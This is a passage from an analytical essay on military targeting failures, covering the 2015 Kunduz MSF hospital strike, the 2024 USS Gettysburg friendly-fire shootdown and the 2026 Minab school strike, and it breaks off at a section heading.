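Taliban fighters took most of Kunduz on 28 September. The next day MSF sent the coordinates of its four sites in the city to the headquarters of Resolute Support, the NATO mission in Afghanistan, and a United Nations official emailed the same information. Staff passed it on, and by 3 October at least 35 people had received the hospital's coordinates by email. Both Bagram headquarters also had them by then. The no-strike database had included the hospital since October 2014. Its managers added MSF's other three sites only on 23 October 2015, nearly three weeks after the strike.

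US Special Forces and Afghan units fought their way into the city on 30 September and occupied the provincial police chief's compound. The Americans planned to stay for 24 hours but were still there on 2 October, because the 500 Afghan troops who should have relieved them never came and the Afghans already in the compound said they would leave if the Americans did. The US ground commander had gone to Kunduz without his headquarters staff, and his soldiers had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. They had planned the operation with a single 1:50,000 map.

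Staff and lawyers at two levels of command reviewed the ground commander's plan for retaking the city. None of them consulted the no-strike list, because the approval procedure did not require it. Hickman also found that each headquarters had relied on the commander's plan and added little work of its own. Anyone who saw the approved plan could reasonably assume that a reviewer had checked it for protected places. No approved plan specifically covered the night of 2 October.

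The ground headquarters gave the commander MSF's locations by voice. He told investigators that he might have received the hospital's coordinates during the fighting, but while in the police compound he had no information with him on protected places. Hickman concluded that the commander did not know where the hospital was but should have.

### A crew without the no-strike data

During heavy attacks on 2 October, the aircraft supporting the soldiers in Kunduz ran out of ammunition. The Special Forces asked for the gunship early, and it took off 69 minutes ahead of schedule. Its crew missed the usual briefing and left without charts of protected places, with only the ground force's position, call sign and radio frequency. Campbell (2015) adds in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that commanders no longer needed the gunship for the original emergency and diverted it in flight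 to the ground commander. If so, the early take-off made the crew miss their briefing and achieved little.

At 18:47, a fires officer at air headquarters, who coordinated air attacks, had emailed the gunship's electronic warfare officer updated mission data that showed the trauma centre. The email had not arrived when the gunship's data link failed at 21:09. The failure also cut off the crew's other electronic messages and their video feed to headquarters. According to its time stamp, the email reached the electronic warfare officer's computer on the afternoon of 4 October.

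The voice radio still worked, and the crew used it for five situation reports that night. Air headquarters could have read the hospital's coordinates to the crew, or relayed them through another aircraft, but its staff never checked whether the email had arrived. The crew did not ask for the missing data either.

Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them. They moved to an orbit about eight miles from the mission area, where the gunship's sensors were less accurate.

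### From correct coordinates to the wrong compound

Afghan special forces planned to clear a compound of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service, that night and asked for air support. The ground commander agreed to have the gunship ready. He spoke to its crew through a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier trained to direct aircraft, who was on his first deployment in that job. Neither man could see the NDS compound, which was about 500 metres from the police compound. They relied on coordinates and descriptions from the Afghans, and the controller did not tell the aircrew this.

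The coordinates were correct, but from the gunship's distant orbit, its TV camera pointed at an open field about 330 metres west of the NDS compound. The camera's operator searched nearby and found the hospital, which he called "the only large complex in the area". The fire control officer then changed the target location in the aircraft's system to the hospital, because it was "most likely" the right place. After that, "the objective" meant the hospital to the aircrew but still meant the NDS compound to the ground force.

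The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field but that the crew could see a large complex 300 metres to the south-west, and asked whether the complex was the objective. The controller answered 15 seconds later that it was. According to Hickman's summary, the controller had asked the ground commander in that time, and the ground commander had asked the Afghans.

That exchange contained enough information to expose the error, because a complex 300 metres from the correct coordinates could not be the target. But 15 seconds was hardly long enough for three parties to work this out, especially through an interpreter. They probably recognised the words "large complex" and took the question as a routine confirmation.

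The crew had a better chance to correct the mistake when the aircraft returned to orbit directly over the city. The camera operator entered the original coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the NDS compound. He told the crew it might be "a county prison with cells" and that they should be "100% sure" of the target before declaring people hostile. The navigator replied "Copy", and the pilot did not respond.

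The controller also said that he had great confidence in the coordinates. The navigator told him that they had led to an open field, which had been true only from the distant orbit, but never told him that they now led to a second compound. The camera operator's objection was well founded, and his colleagues heard it, but the crew never passed the most important part of it to anyone outside the aircraft.

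### One description for two compounds

The crew now asked for a better description of the target. The ground commander's information came from the Afghans through an interpreter. The commander gave the description to the controller, who passed it to the navigator. It included an outer wall, several buildings inside and an arched gate. When the crew asked where the gate was, the controller said it was on the north side.

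Most of the description would have fitted many compounds in an Afghan city. Only the gate distinguished the hospital from the NDS compound, the intended target, and that detail matched the hospital. The hospital had a covered vehicle entrance on its north side, while the NDS compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew discussed whether the hospital's entrance counted as arched and decided that it matched. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" which compound was the objective. They trusted the description over the coordinates because it seemed so specific.

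After this, the two sides could use the same words for different places without noticing. When the controller spoke of "the objective", the ground commander pictured the NDS compound and the crew looked at the hospital. The controller also referred to the place that the crew's sensor "is on right now", which gave the crew the false impression that he could see their video. Hickman mentions a device that had no usable batteries, but the redactions hide what it was.

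The final confirmation had the same weakness. The navigator asked whether the building to strike was the large T-shaped one in the centre of the compound, and the controller said it was. Hickman's summary attributes this to the Afghans' description, but in the exchanges he quotes, the aircrew brings up the shape and the controller only agrees. Hickman criticised the navigator for asking leading questions. A question such as "What shape is the building?" might have produced a different answer.

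Reading out the coordinates of the compound the crew was watching would have been a much better test. The crew had the coordinates throughout but did not give them to the ground force, and the ground commander and controller never asked for them.

Staff at the ground headquarters thought the Afghans were heading for a third building, an NDS prison in the south of the city, and had sent a Predator drone to watch it. The gunship's crew had meanwhile begun calling their own target "the prison complex", so anyone at headquarters who heard that phrase would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

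### The decision to fire

The crew saw nine people walking around the hospital grounds and reported them to the controller as adult males. He replied at once that the Taliban controlled the compound and that all nine were therefore hostile. Declaring them hostile broke the mission's rules, because the ground commander was relying only on Afghan reports and had not identified any threat himself. The crew had seen nobody with a weapon, but they did not tell the controller that or describe what the nine people were doing.

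Over the next half hour the controller's messages became harder to interpret. He talked about softening the target for the Afghan force. When the navigator asked what he meant, the controller said the commander wanted to "destroy targets of all opportunity that may impede partner forces' success". The fire control officer asked his colleagues whether this meant they should shoot. The camera operator said the controller was being very vague. Later the controller asked for a "PAX cocktail" ("PAX" is military shorthand for people), and the crew had to guess what kind of ammunition he wanted.

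The rules of engagement allowed the ground commander to call for fire in defence of his own soldiers and certain Afghan units, but only Campbell could approve destroying a building in preparation for an Afghan assault. At about 02:02 the ground commander requested the strike. By his account, he heard heavy gunfire to the west and believed that the Afghan convoy had stopped under fire near its target. An Afghan commander had also asked him to "strike now".

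The convoy was about nine kilometres away, near the airfield, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship's crew had been tracking it with an infrared sensor and sending the commander updates. Hickman called the commander's account implausible and concluded that he had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement.

When the crew asked which rule applied, the controller cited self-defence of the force and its partners. Although nothing the crew had seen supported this, the pilot authorised the attack, and the gunship fired 211 rounds, mostly at the main hospital building and the people around it.

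### What headquarters knew before the strike

Until 02:07 only the aircrew knew the exact location of the building they were about to hit. The electronic warfare officer then radioed its coordinates to air headquarters, less than a minute before the first round. Nobody there acknowledged the message, read the coordinates back or plotted them.

| Group | What it knew at 02:07 | What it did not know |
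|---|---|---|
| Aircrew | The target's exact location, the convoy's position, and that they had seen no threat | That the building was a hospital |
| Ground commander and controller | The correct coordinates of the NDS compound | Which compound the crew was watching |
| Ground headquarters | The hospital's location | Where the gunship was aiming |
| Air headquarters | The hospital's location and the target's coordinates | That the two matched |

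Air headquarters therefore had the coordinates of both the hospital and the target, as well as access to the no-strike list. Anyone who compared them would have seen that the gunship was about to fire on a protected place. The headquarters' fires officer had also emailed the hospital's location to the crew seven hours earlier.

Campbell gives two reasons for the failure. Without video or electronic messages, the staff had little idea what the crew was looking at, and they believed that the soldiers in Kunduz needed immediate protection. Hickman adds that the electronic warfare officer used the wrong radio procedure. The crew also sent the coordinates so late that a staff officer would have had less than a minute to write them down, check them and order the crew to wait. If the crew had sent them at 01:10, air headquarters would have had almost an hour.

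Campbell also acknowledged that the force had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list. The aircraft could carry the list, headquarters staff could display it and planners could consult it, but no procedure required any of this before the crew fired.

At least one member of the crew had watched the same hospital on a previous mission without realising what it was. MSF staff had placed two MSF flags on the roof the afternoon before the attack, but the hospital had no red cross or red crescent. Campbell says the crew could not identify any sign of its protected status at night. Hickman thought an internationally recognised symbol might have prevented the strike. He also noted that the hospital was well lit, which should have made the crew doubt it was a Taliban command post.

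### From MSF's first call to the ceasefire

At about 02:19, eleven minutes into the attack, MSF's country representative told an officer at the ground headquarters by phone that an airstrike was hitting the hospital. Other MSF staff and the UN's humanitarian office contacted several other commands. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that fighting all around the city made it unclear to officials at first who was attacking the hospital.

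The officer told the operations centre, where a colleague radioed the gunship and got the target's coordinates. The ground headquarters could now compare the two locations that air headquarters had failed to compare.

Instead, about two minutes later, the radio operator at headquarters asked the crew whether their fire was affecting a large compound to the south, which he named as the Kunduz trauma centre. The crew replied that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. The operator seems to have thought that the hospital was south of the target, and the crew thought that they were hitting the NDS compound. Neither side realised that the T-shaped building was the hospital.

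The caller then asked whether the target had been firing on friendly forces or was only a reported position. The crew said the controller had reported the building as under Taliban control and that the Afghan convoy was heading there. This should have raised more doubt, because it meant the crew had not seen an attack from the building. But the caller accepted the answer, and nobody at the ground headquarters ordered the crew to stop firing while they checked.

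The officer who had taken the first call phoned MSF again to confirm the hospital's coordinates. He returned to the operations centre at 02:33 and said, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." Another passage in Hickman's report gives 02:25 as the time the headquarters realised this, and the report does not explain the difference. If the earlier time is correct, staff knew about the mistake for 13 minutes before the crew received an order to stop.

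The message then went down the chain of command. An officer called the ground commander and asked him to contact the operations centre on another system. Staff there told him what was happening, and he told the controller, who radioed the aircraft at 02:38. Headquarters had spoken directly to the crew by radio only minutes earlier and could have ordered them to hold fire more quickly that way, even if the ground commander had to confirm the order afterwards.

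Central Command writes that the ground commander halted the strike at about 02:38. But the gunship had fired its last round at the hospital a minute earlier, and Campbell also says it had already stopped, so the order may only have prevented further firing. One round was stuck in an overheated gun. Someone whose name the military redacted gave the crew permission to fire it at the target, then called a ceasefire. The crew fired the round into an open field instead.

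Twenty-five minutes after the order, a UN representative telephoned Resolute Support to report the bombing. The civilians had the right information and several phone numbers, but none of their contacts could stop the gunship directly. Still, the first call reached the right headquarters within about 11 minutes of the first shot. Most of the remaining delay came from officers who tried to establish the facts before interrupting the attack, when they could have paused it first. A pause would have done the ground force very little harm, because the convoy was nine kilometres away and no one at the target was firing, but headquarters did not know that.

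### Whether one person with all the facts would have fired

Hickman found that no one involved knew the target was a hospital. He also found no sign of an attack from it, so a commander who knew it was a hospital and had the aircrew's observations would almost certainly have held fire.

Equipment failures are a weaker explanation. The lost data link left the crew without the no-strike data, and the distant orbit led them to the wrong compound. But the voice radio worked, and the camera pointed to the correct compound once the aircraft was overhead, so the crew then had the information they needed to correct the first mistake. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) also cites fatigue. Fatigue could explain some of the ground commander's poor judgement, but it explains less about officers at Bagram.

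The strongest rival explanation is that the ground commander had no right to order the strike. Hickman thought it unreasonable to regard even the NDS compound as a lawful target, because nobody had identified a threat there. If the commander had followed the rules of engagement, the crew's confusion would have been harmless. The crew could also have refused, since they knew the convoy was safe. The gunship was firing at a building because the rules were disregarded, and divided information explains only why that building was the hospital.

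Some facts have led people to suspect that someone meant to hit the hospital. About half its patients at the end of September were Taliban fighters, and US intelligence believed that insurgents had visited it. MSF openly treated Taliban fighters, who keep their legal protection when they are wounded and out of combat. Hickman found no intelligence report confirming that the Taliban used the site as a base or weapons store, and he concluded that the Afghan mission had not targeted it. The correct Afghan coordinates and the crew's recorded confusion support his conclusion. The north-gate description is harder to explain, and investigators apparently could not establish which Afghan had supplied some of the information.

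### The findings and the punishments

Hickman found that the ground commander and aircrew had violated the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. They had not distinguished between civilians and combatants, and without evidence of a lawful target they should have presumed that the compound was civilian. The American Society of International Law notes that both sets of rules also required them to take adequate precautions.

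Central Command nevertheless concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. It reasoned that the term usually applies to intentional attacks on civilians or protected places, while this attack resulted from "unintentional human errors" and equipment failures. But Campbell had approved Hickman's finding that the ground commander willfully broke the rules. The two findings are compatible only if intent means knowing that the target was a hospital, since a commander can knowingly exceed his authority without knowing what building he is destroying.

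Campbell accepted Hickman's answers to the specific questions he had set, but rejected many of the general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. The general findings he kept dealt with risk management, planning, staffing, poor understanding of the rules, and the gunship's reliance on one data link. He also replaced Hickman's recommendations with his own, using some of Hickman's ideas. The rejected text is blacked out in the released version, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was irrelevant.

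Campbell was involved in the events he reviewed. His headquarters had received and distributed MSF's coordinates. On 30 September he had sharply questioned an Afghan commander by video link about retaking the city, and the US ground commander left that meeting believing that failure was not an option. To make the inquiry more independent, Campbell had asked for investigators from outside Afghanistan, who interviewed more than 65 witnesses and visited the hospital. But he appointed Hickman and decided which findings would stand. At the November 2015 briefing, Campbell's spokesman would not say whether the general was a subject of the investigation, according to Defense One's *Kunduz Investigation Blames Aircrew, SOF Commander, Computers*.

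Investigators named 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might justify punishment. Campbell dealt with twelve of them, with measures ranging from retraining and counselling to letters of reprimand and removal from command. He sent five cases, including that of one of the twelve, an officer he had already removed from command, to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. Votel issued four letters of reprimand or admonishment and ordered boards to review the flight certification of three aircrew members. Army Special Operations Command reprimanded the fifth person, who also had to requalify for the job.

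None of the 16 faced a court-martial (RFE/RL, 2016). Defense Secretary Ashton Carter supported the two generals' decisions. Central Command noted that a reprimand can limit an officer's chances of promotion.

### MSF's objections

MSF rejected the military's conclusion and the process that produced it. On 4 October, before any investigation had reported, it said there was a clear presumption of a war crime and demanded an inquiry by an independent international body, according to International Business Times UK's *MSF calls bombing of Afghan hospital a 'war crime'* (2015). After Campbell's briefing in November, MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, accused the US forces of "gross negligence". In *MSF Initial Reaction to US Military Investigation into Kunduz Attack*, he argued that the parties to the conflict should not be the only ones to investigate the attack.

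After the report came out, MSF (2016) acknowledged the military's effort but disputed the legal test, arguing that an attack can be a grave breach of humanitarian law even if the attackers did not intend it. Human Rights Watch had also called for a criminal investigation into whether the attackers had acted knowingly or recklessly (Newsweek Pakistan, *Pressure grows for independent probe into Kunduz hospital strike*). The disagreement is therefore partly about law, and Hickman's evidence that the crew did not know about the hospital does not settle whether people who ignored so many warnings were reckless.

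MSF had asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to investigate, but had received no answer by the end of April 2016. MSF considered the punishments too light for the deaths and the loss of the hospital, and it objected that victims' families could not sue the US military. *Heat grows on US for independent probe into MSF hospital strike* reported that Campbell's spokesman had already described the American investigation as "full and impartial".

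A separate list of questions from MSF (2016) bears more directly on how the force was organised. MSF asked who should have called off an aircraft that had lost its main communications, and why that person had not done so. It asked whether Afghan troops had warned the Americans that the gunship was hitting the wrong place. It also asked the military to explain why it estimated that the attack lasted about 30 minutes, when MSF had found that it lasted roughly an hour. The gunship's recordings are strong evidence for the shorter time, but the military had not released them for outsiders to check.

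Hickman counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded, with seven bodies still unidentified. MSF later raised its count of the dead to 42. Central Command said it had relied mainly on MSF for these figures and had not verified them independently.

### What the military changed

Some changes came quickly after the strike. Before the end of October 2015, Resolute Support and the special operations command had added the no-strike list to their procedure for approving plans. By November the military had given more than 9,000 personnel extra training on the rules of engagement and on who could authorise an attack.

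Campbell also ordered units to apply the no-strike list and had staff verify the coordinates of MSF facilities and similar ones. Crews now loaded the list into their aircraft's systems before take-off, so they no longer depended on an email reaching them in flight. Campbell issued a new tactical directive and a new targeting procedure, both classified, and gave MSF's leaders direct contact details for the US command centre.

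The Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital, and US commanders made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families.

Loading the list before take-off fixed the most obvious gap, but a list helps only if someone checks the target against it. The public summary of the changes mentions no rule requiring headquarters to read back a crew's coordinates and check them before the crew fires, although the classified procedure may contain one. The contact line for MSF would also have solved only part of the problem, because in 2015 the first call reached a US headquarters in time to shorten the attack, but the staff who received it did not order the crew to stop.

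## USS Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second passed about 100 feet from another jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

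The ships belonged to the same carrier strike group, and the Gettysburg ran the group's air defence. Its captain, Justin Hodges, and his watch team mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

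Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different strike group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released the 152-page report on 4 December 2025 but blacked out names, punishments and many conclusions. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to correct a colleague or superior who is making a mistake.

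### A cruiser that had been away from its group

The Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December, a few days after the Truman. It had operated with the Truman's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and the crews had not trained together much before that. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise for the group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One official in the group told investigators that the group had worked through a list of drills without time to try a different approach when something failed.

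The strike on 21 December was the group's first against the Houthis, and the Gettysburg's officers took no part in planning it. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defence brief for the night, but not every unit received it. The Gettysburg, which served as the group's air and missile defence commander, had not fully approved the brief. Investigators found that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the strike would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

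The Houthis then responded sooner than the crew expected, and the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times. He therefore knew the aircraft were no longer following the original plan. His watch team had not understood the original plan, so the change made it harder to know which jets were still in the air.

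### Faults in the identification equipment

Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have identified the jets automatically, but both had been unreliable on the Gettysburg for weeks. IFF now uses Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. Link 16 is a radio data network on which each aircraft regularly transmits its position and identity.

Watchstanders said that the IFF system intermittently showed old replies, showed no Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with the tracks it received from other ships and aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* cites a Navy officer who said that the underlying IFF problem also affected other types of warship. According to Business Insider's article on the report, which Ubirata Online reposted, early in the deployment the Navy had noticed "significant degradation" in the Gettysburg's ability to exchange data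 with other units.

The cruiser's watch changed while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF had malfunctioned. They therefore had no special reason to distrust a missing reply.

The Link 16 network was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT. It came back more than two hours before the Gettysburg fired, so the outage alone cannot explain why the jets looked hostile. But investigators listed a separate fault in how the ship handled the aircraft's position and identity messages, which meant the cruiser could be connected to the network and still fail to show a friendly aircraft as friendly.

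Two further problems reduced what the crew could see. A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the crew had to limit the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the engagement. The group's E-2D Hawkeye, an airborne radar aircraft, was having trouble with its radar. When the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens, they were labeled "unknown".

The watch team also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so to them any unknown object flying towards the ships was probably an enemy. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had made a similar assumption.

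### The shots and the missing ceasefire order

The times below are in GMT. Local time was already 22 December when the missiles flew.

| Time (GMT), 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| about 17:00 | The carrier's aircraft leave to strike Houthi targets |
| about 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | Jets begin returning, the cruiser's watch changes and its helicopter lands |
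| 23:25 | The Gettysburg begins firing; the group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| by 23:26 | The Gettysburg has fired at a second jet |
| until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The crew of the first jet watched the missile leave the ship and thought it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. Then it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another missile coming. They accelerated and kept their hands near the ejection handle until the missile's rocket motor burned out. The Washington Times writes that this missile "deactivated" before impact. The aircrew said it missed and exploded in the water, and their account gives no sign that anyone on the cruiser aborted it.

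Calls to cease fire went out, but people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear them, according to TWZ. An order from the strike group's staff might have been harder to miss. The battle watch captain represented the strike group's admiral and had authority to stop the engagement. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread among the staff, but investigators found that this officer did not order the cruiser to hold fire, break off or cease fire for almost five minutes.

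A faster order would probably not have saved the first jet, since the earliest warning that investigators identified on the staff came at about the time of the launch. The second missile followed within about a minute, but investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped that shot, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports. An immediate order would also have protected the third jet. The staff gave no order for five minutes, so that jet's safety depended on the cruiser's own crew.

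The group worked under "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless a superior overrules him. This suits missile defence because a ship under attack cannot wait for permission, but it also makes a superior's silence weak evidence that anyone has checked the target. The cruiser's team could take silence as agreement, while the staff could assume that the team knew something they did not, because the cruiser had a powerful radar and was responsible for air defence. The captain of the USS Sides had deferred to the Vincennes for that reason in 1988.

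### Who knew that the jets were friendly

Investigators criticised the slow ceasefire and also found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not provide forceful backup. The Washington Times quotes a related finding that the cruiser's operators should have recognised the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points". These findings are good evidence that the necessary facts were available within the force, but weaker evidence of who knew each fact before the first launch. The best documented observation, the lawyer's sighting of friendly symbols, came only as the shooting began.

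Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, makes more specific claims in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He published the essay months before the Navy released its report and did not name his informants, so his details should be treated with caution. He writes that people on the carrier knew all along that the first jet was friendly, and that one of them said so on the air defence radio circuit but did not repeat it or insist strongly enough to be heard over the other traffic.

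He also describes two operators on the Gettysburg who had identified the jet but did not tell the captain aloud. One received a valid encrypted reply from it before the helicopter landed. The ship then lost track of the jet when the crew restricted the radar, and when the radar picked it up again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. The other operator recognised the jet's radar emissions and reported them by pressing a button, but a software fault delayed the message.

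If Eyer is right, someone on the carrier objected but was not heard, and people in the cruiser's combat information centre each had only part of the information. The official criticism of weak backup fits this account but does not confirm the individual stories.

According to him, the cruiser's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before every shot and will not fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. But faulty software was delaying Mode 5 messages, along with Link 16 identity messages and reports from electronic warfare operators. This final check therefore depended on the same equipment that had earlier failed to identify the aircraft. If the reply was delayed at the same point, a second query could not correct the error, and both failures would have had a common source.

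Eyer concludes that these faults made the engagement "inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which several people could have prevented it by speaking up. Faulty software explains why the screens were wrong, but not why a person who had the right answer failed to get it to the captain.

### Low awareness and an unreasonable decision

The investigators concluded that Hodges "had low situational awareness", that his team "was unable to help him regain it", and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The last conclusion seems at first to conflict with the others, because a captain who does not know what is happening around his ship, and whose team cannot tell him, may make a terrible decision that is still reasonable given what he believes.

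The two verdicts differ partly because the reviewers used different standards. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision against all the information available to Hodges, including information that may never have reached him. The admirals who reviewed the 1988 shootdown asked whether the Vincennes's captain had acted reasonably on the information he was getting, which is an easier test to pass. The verdicts alone therefore don't show that Hodges behaved worse.

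The conclusions also apply to different periods. The finding about awareness mainly describes the last minutes, when the watch team was giving Hodges a false picture. In the finding about his decision, as TWZ quotes it, investigators cited the ship's defective equipment and the poor proficiency of watchstanders on the ship and across the group. They added that he had been able to understand and mitigate both. Part of his failure therefore happened before the jets appeared. He could have made sure every new watch knew the IFF was unreliable, or required stronger evidence before firing at an unknown track.

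One finding attributes the failure to the flow of information through the combat information centre, and the other to the captain's preparation and judgement. They are compatible if a captain has a duty to recognise when he has lost track of friendly aircraft and to become more careful about firing. That duty is reasonable but hard to carry out when he believes a cruise missile is coming, because he could lose the ship by waiting.

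Whether the criticism of Hodges is fair depends heavily on what he knew about the equipment. If he knew the IFF was failing, he had little reason to trust an "unknown" label, and his decision was clearly imprudent. If his crew had not told him, more of the blame belongs to the people who should have reported it. Investigators found that information about the faults did not travel up the chain of command properly. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him. The shortened exercise and the software faults are plausible examples of constraints beyond his control.

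Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found fault up and down the chain of command but blamed Hodges most heavily. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some responsibility, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from its poor equipment and limited proficiency. Commanders could have known for weeks that the cruiser had faulty IFF, degraded data links and little practice with the group, but no one assessed these problems together before sending it into combat.

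### What had changed since 1988

The Gettysburg's crew had a much better chance of identifying the aircraft than the Vincennes's crew in 1988. These were American jets with encrypted transponders and Link 16, returning to a carrier in the same group. The ships could share tracks over faster networks. The Navy also had 36 years of experience with the problem and Admiral Crowe's recommendation of a second check on critical reports.

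Better connections did let more people see some of the correct information. The admiral in Bahrain could not see the airliner's track in 1988, whereas in 2024 even a lawyer on the strike group's staff could see that a supposed missile was friendly. But the cruiser and the staff did not necessarily see the same label on the same aircraft. Someone who trusted the shared display might reasonably assume that the cruiser's crew could see the friendly symbol too, and so have less reason to mention it.

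The investigators found that people had relied too much on the ship's technology, with an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Commanders had made a similar assumption about the Patriot network in 2003. The Gettysburg's crew at least had working voice radio and colleagues who could recognise the aircraft. Anyone who had considered the returning jets, the broken IFF and the friendly tracks together would almost certainly have held fire. It is unclear whether anyone could have put those facts together before the first launch without an earlier warning that the IFF was failing, but the investigators thought there had been time.

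### Repairs and accountability

The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting defects in the Aegis combat system. It also started 15 training initiatives, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The software repairs address a fault that affected ships across the fleet, but they do less to help when a watchstander knows the truth and does not insist on it. Whether watchstanders insist depends on training and on whether crews have had time to work together.

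Officials told reporters that they had taken accountability actions but refused to list them, so the public cannot tell whether the battle watch captain or the admiral faced any consequences. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says he was relieved of his post, while The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. Accounts from some of the aircrew reached social media before the report came out, and investigators attributed this to anger that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or being held responsible.

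According to Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, allied air defences caused a larger loss in March 2026, when Kuwaiti operators with a cluttered radar picture mistook three US F-15E fighters for Iranian threats and shot them down. All six crew members survived. Laird's explanation comes from an opinion article, not published investigation findings, and lacks the detail to show whether anyone in the coalition had information that could have stopped the shots.

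## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American intelligence still classified the building as part of a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite wing of Iran's military, although it had been a school for years.

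The missiles at Minab hit the place that planners had chosen, but the record of what stood there was wrong, and nobody corrected it in the years before the launch. At Kunduz, by contrast, the no-strike database included the hospital, and the gunship's crew aimed at the wrong building.

### An account from unnamed officials

The Pentagon investigated the strike but has not published its report, so most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials who described the inquiry to reporters. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September 2026 Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Its sources included officials directly involved in the inquiry, who said they could share only limited information. An earlier Los Angeles Times article, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*,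 is also Bloomberg's work, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Outsiders cannot check the officials' statements against tapes, as investigators could for the Vincennes, and some officials may have reasons to blame software, another agency or the defense secretary.

Counts of the dead also differ. The figures of more than 150 dead and at least 123 children come from the September investigation. In June the same news agency had estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But Al-Monitor (2026) quotes Iranian officials in Geneva as saying that all 168 were children. United Nations investigators counted at least 178 civilians killed in Minab and in a second strike, on the town of Lamerd. They attributed 22 of those deaths to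 Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| by about 2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from the IRGC compound |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database |
| after 2019 | Several more reviews of the building leave the database entry uncorrected |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven, a targeting system, with other proposed targets |
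| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school |
| March 2026 | Military investigators reach a preliminary finding of US responsibility |
| April 2026 | Central Command receives the investigation report |
| 17 September 2026 | UN investigators publish their finding of a probable war crime |

### From military compound to school

The school building once stood inside the perimeter of the IRGC compound. Military Times reported that it was less than 100 yards from the naval installation and that Amnesty International dated the wall separating it from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reported that the separating walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. By 2018, a commercial satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground.

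Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a later image, taken on 1 December 2025, three months before the strike. It shows people in front of the school, whose grounds and walls seem freshly painted. It also shows new walls and gates at the IRGC compound next door, along with two probable new guard positions. An analyst who looked at the site as a whole could have seen a military base that was still growing, which may be why the old classification seemed right. Officials have not explained what the reviewers thought they were looking at.

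Public information was enough to find the school. It had its own website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

### The analyst's remark

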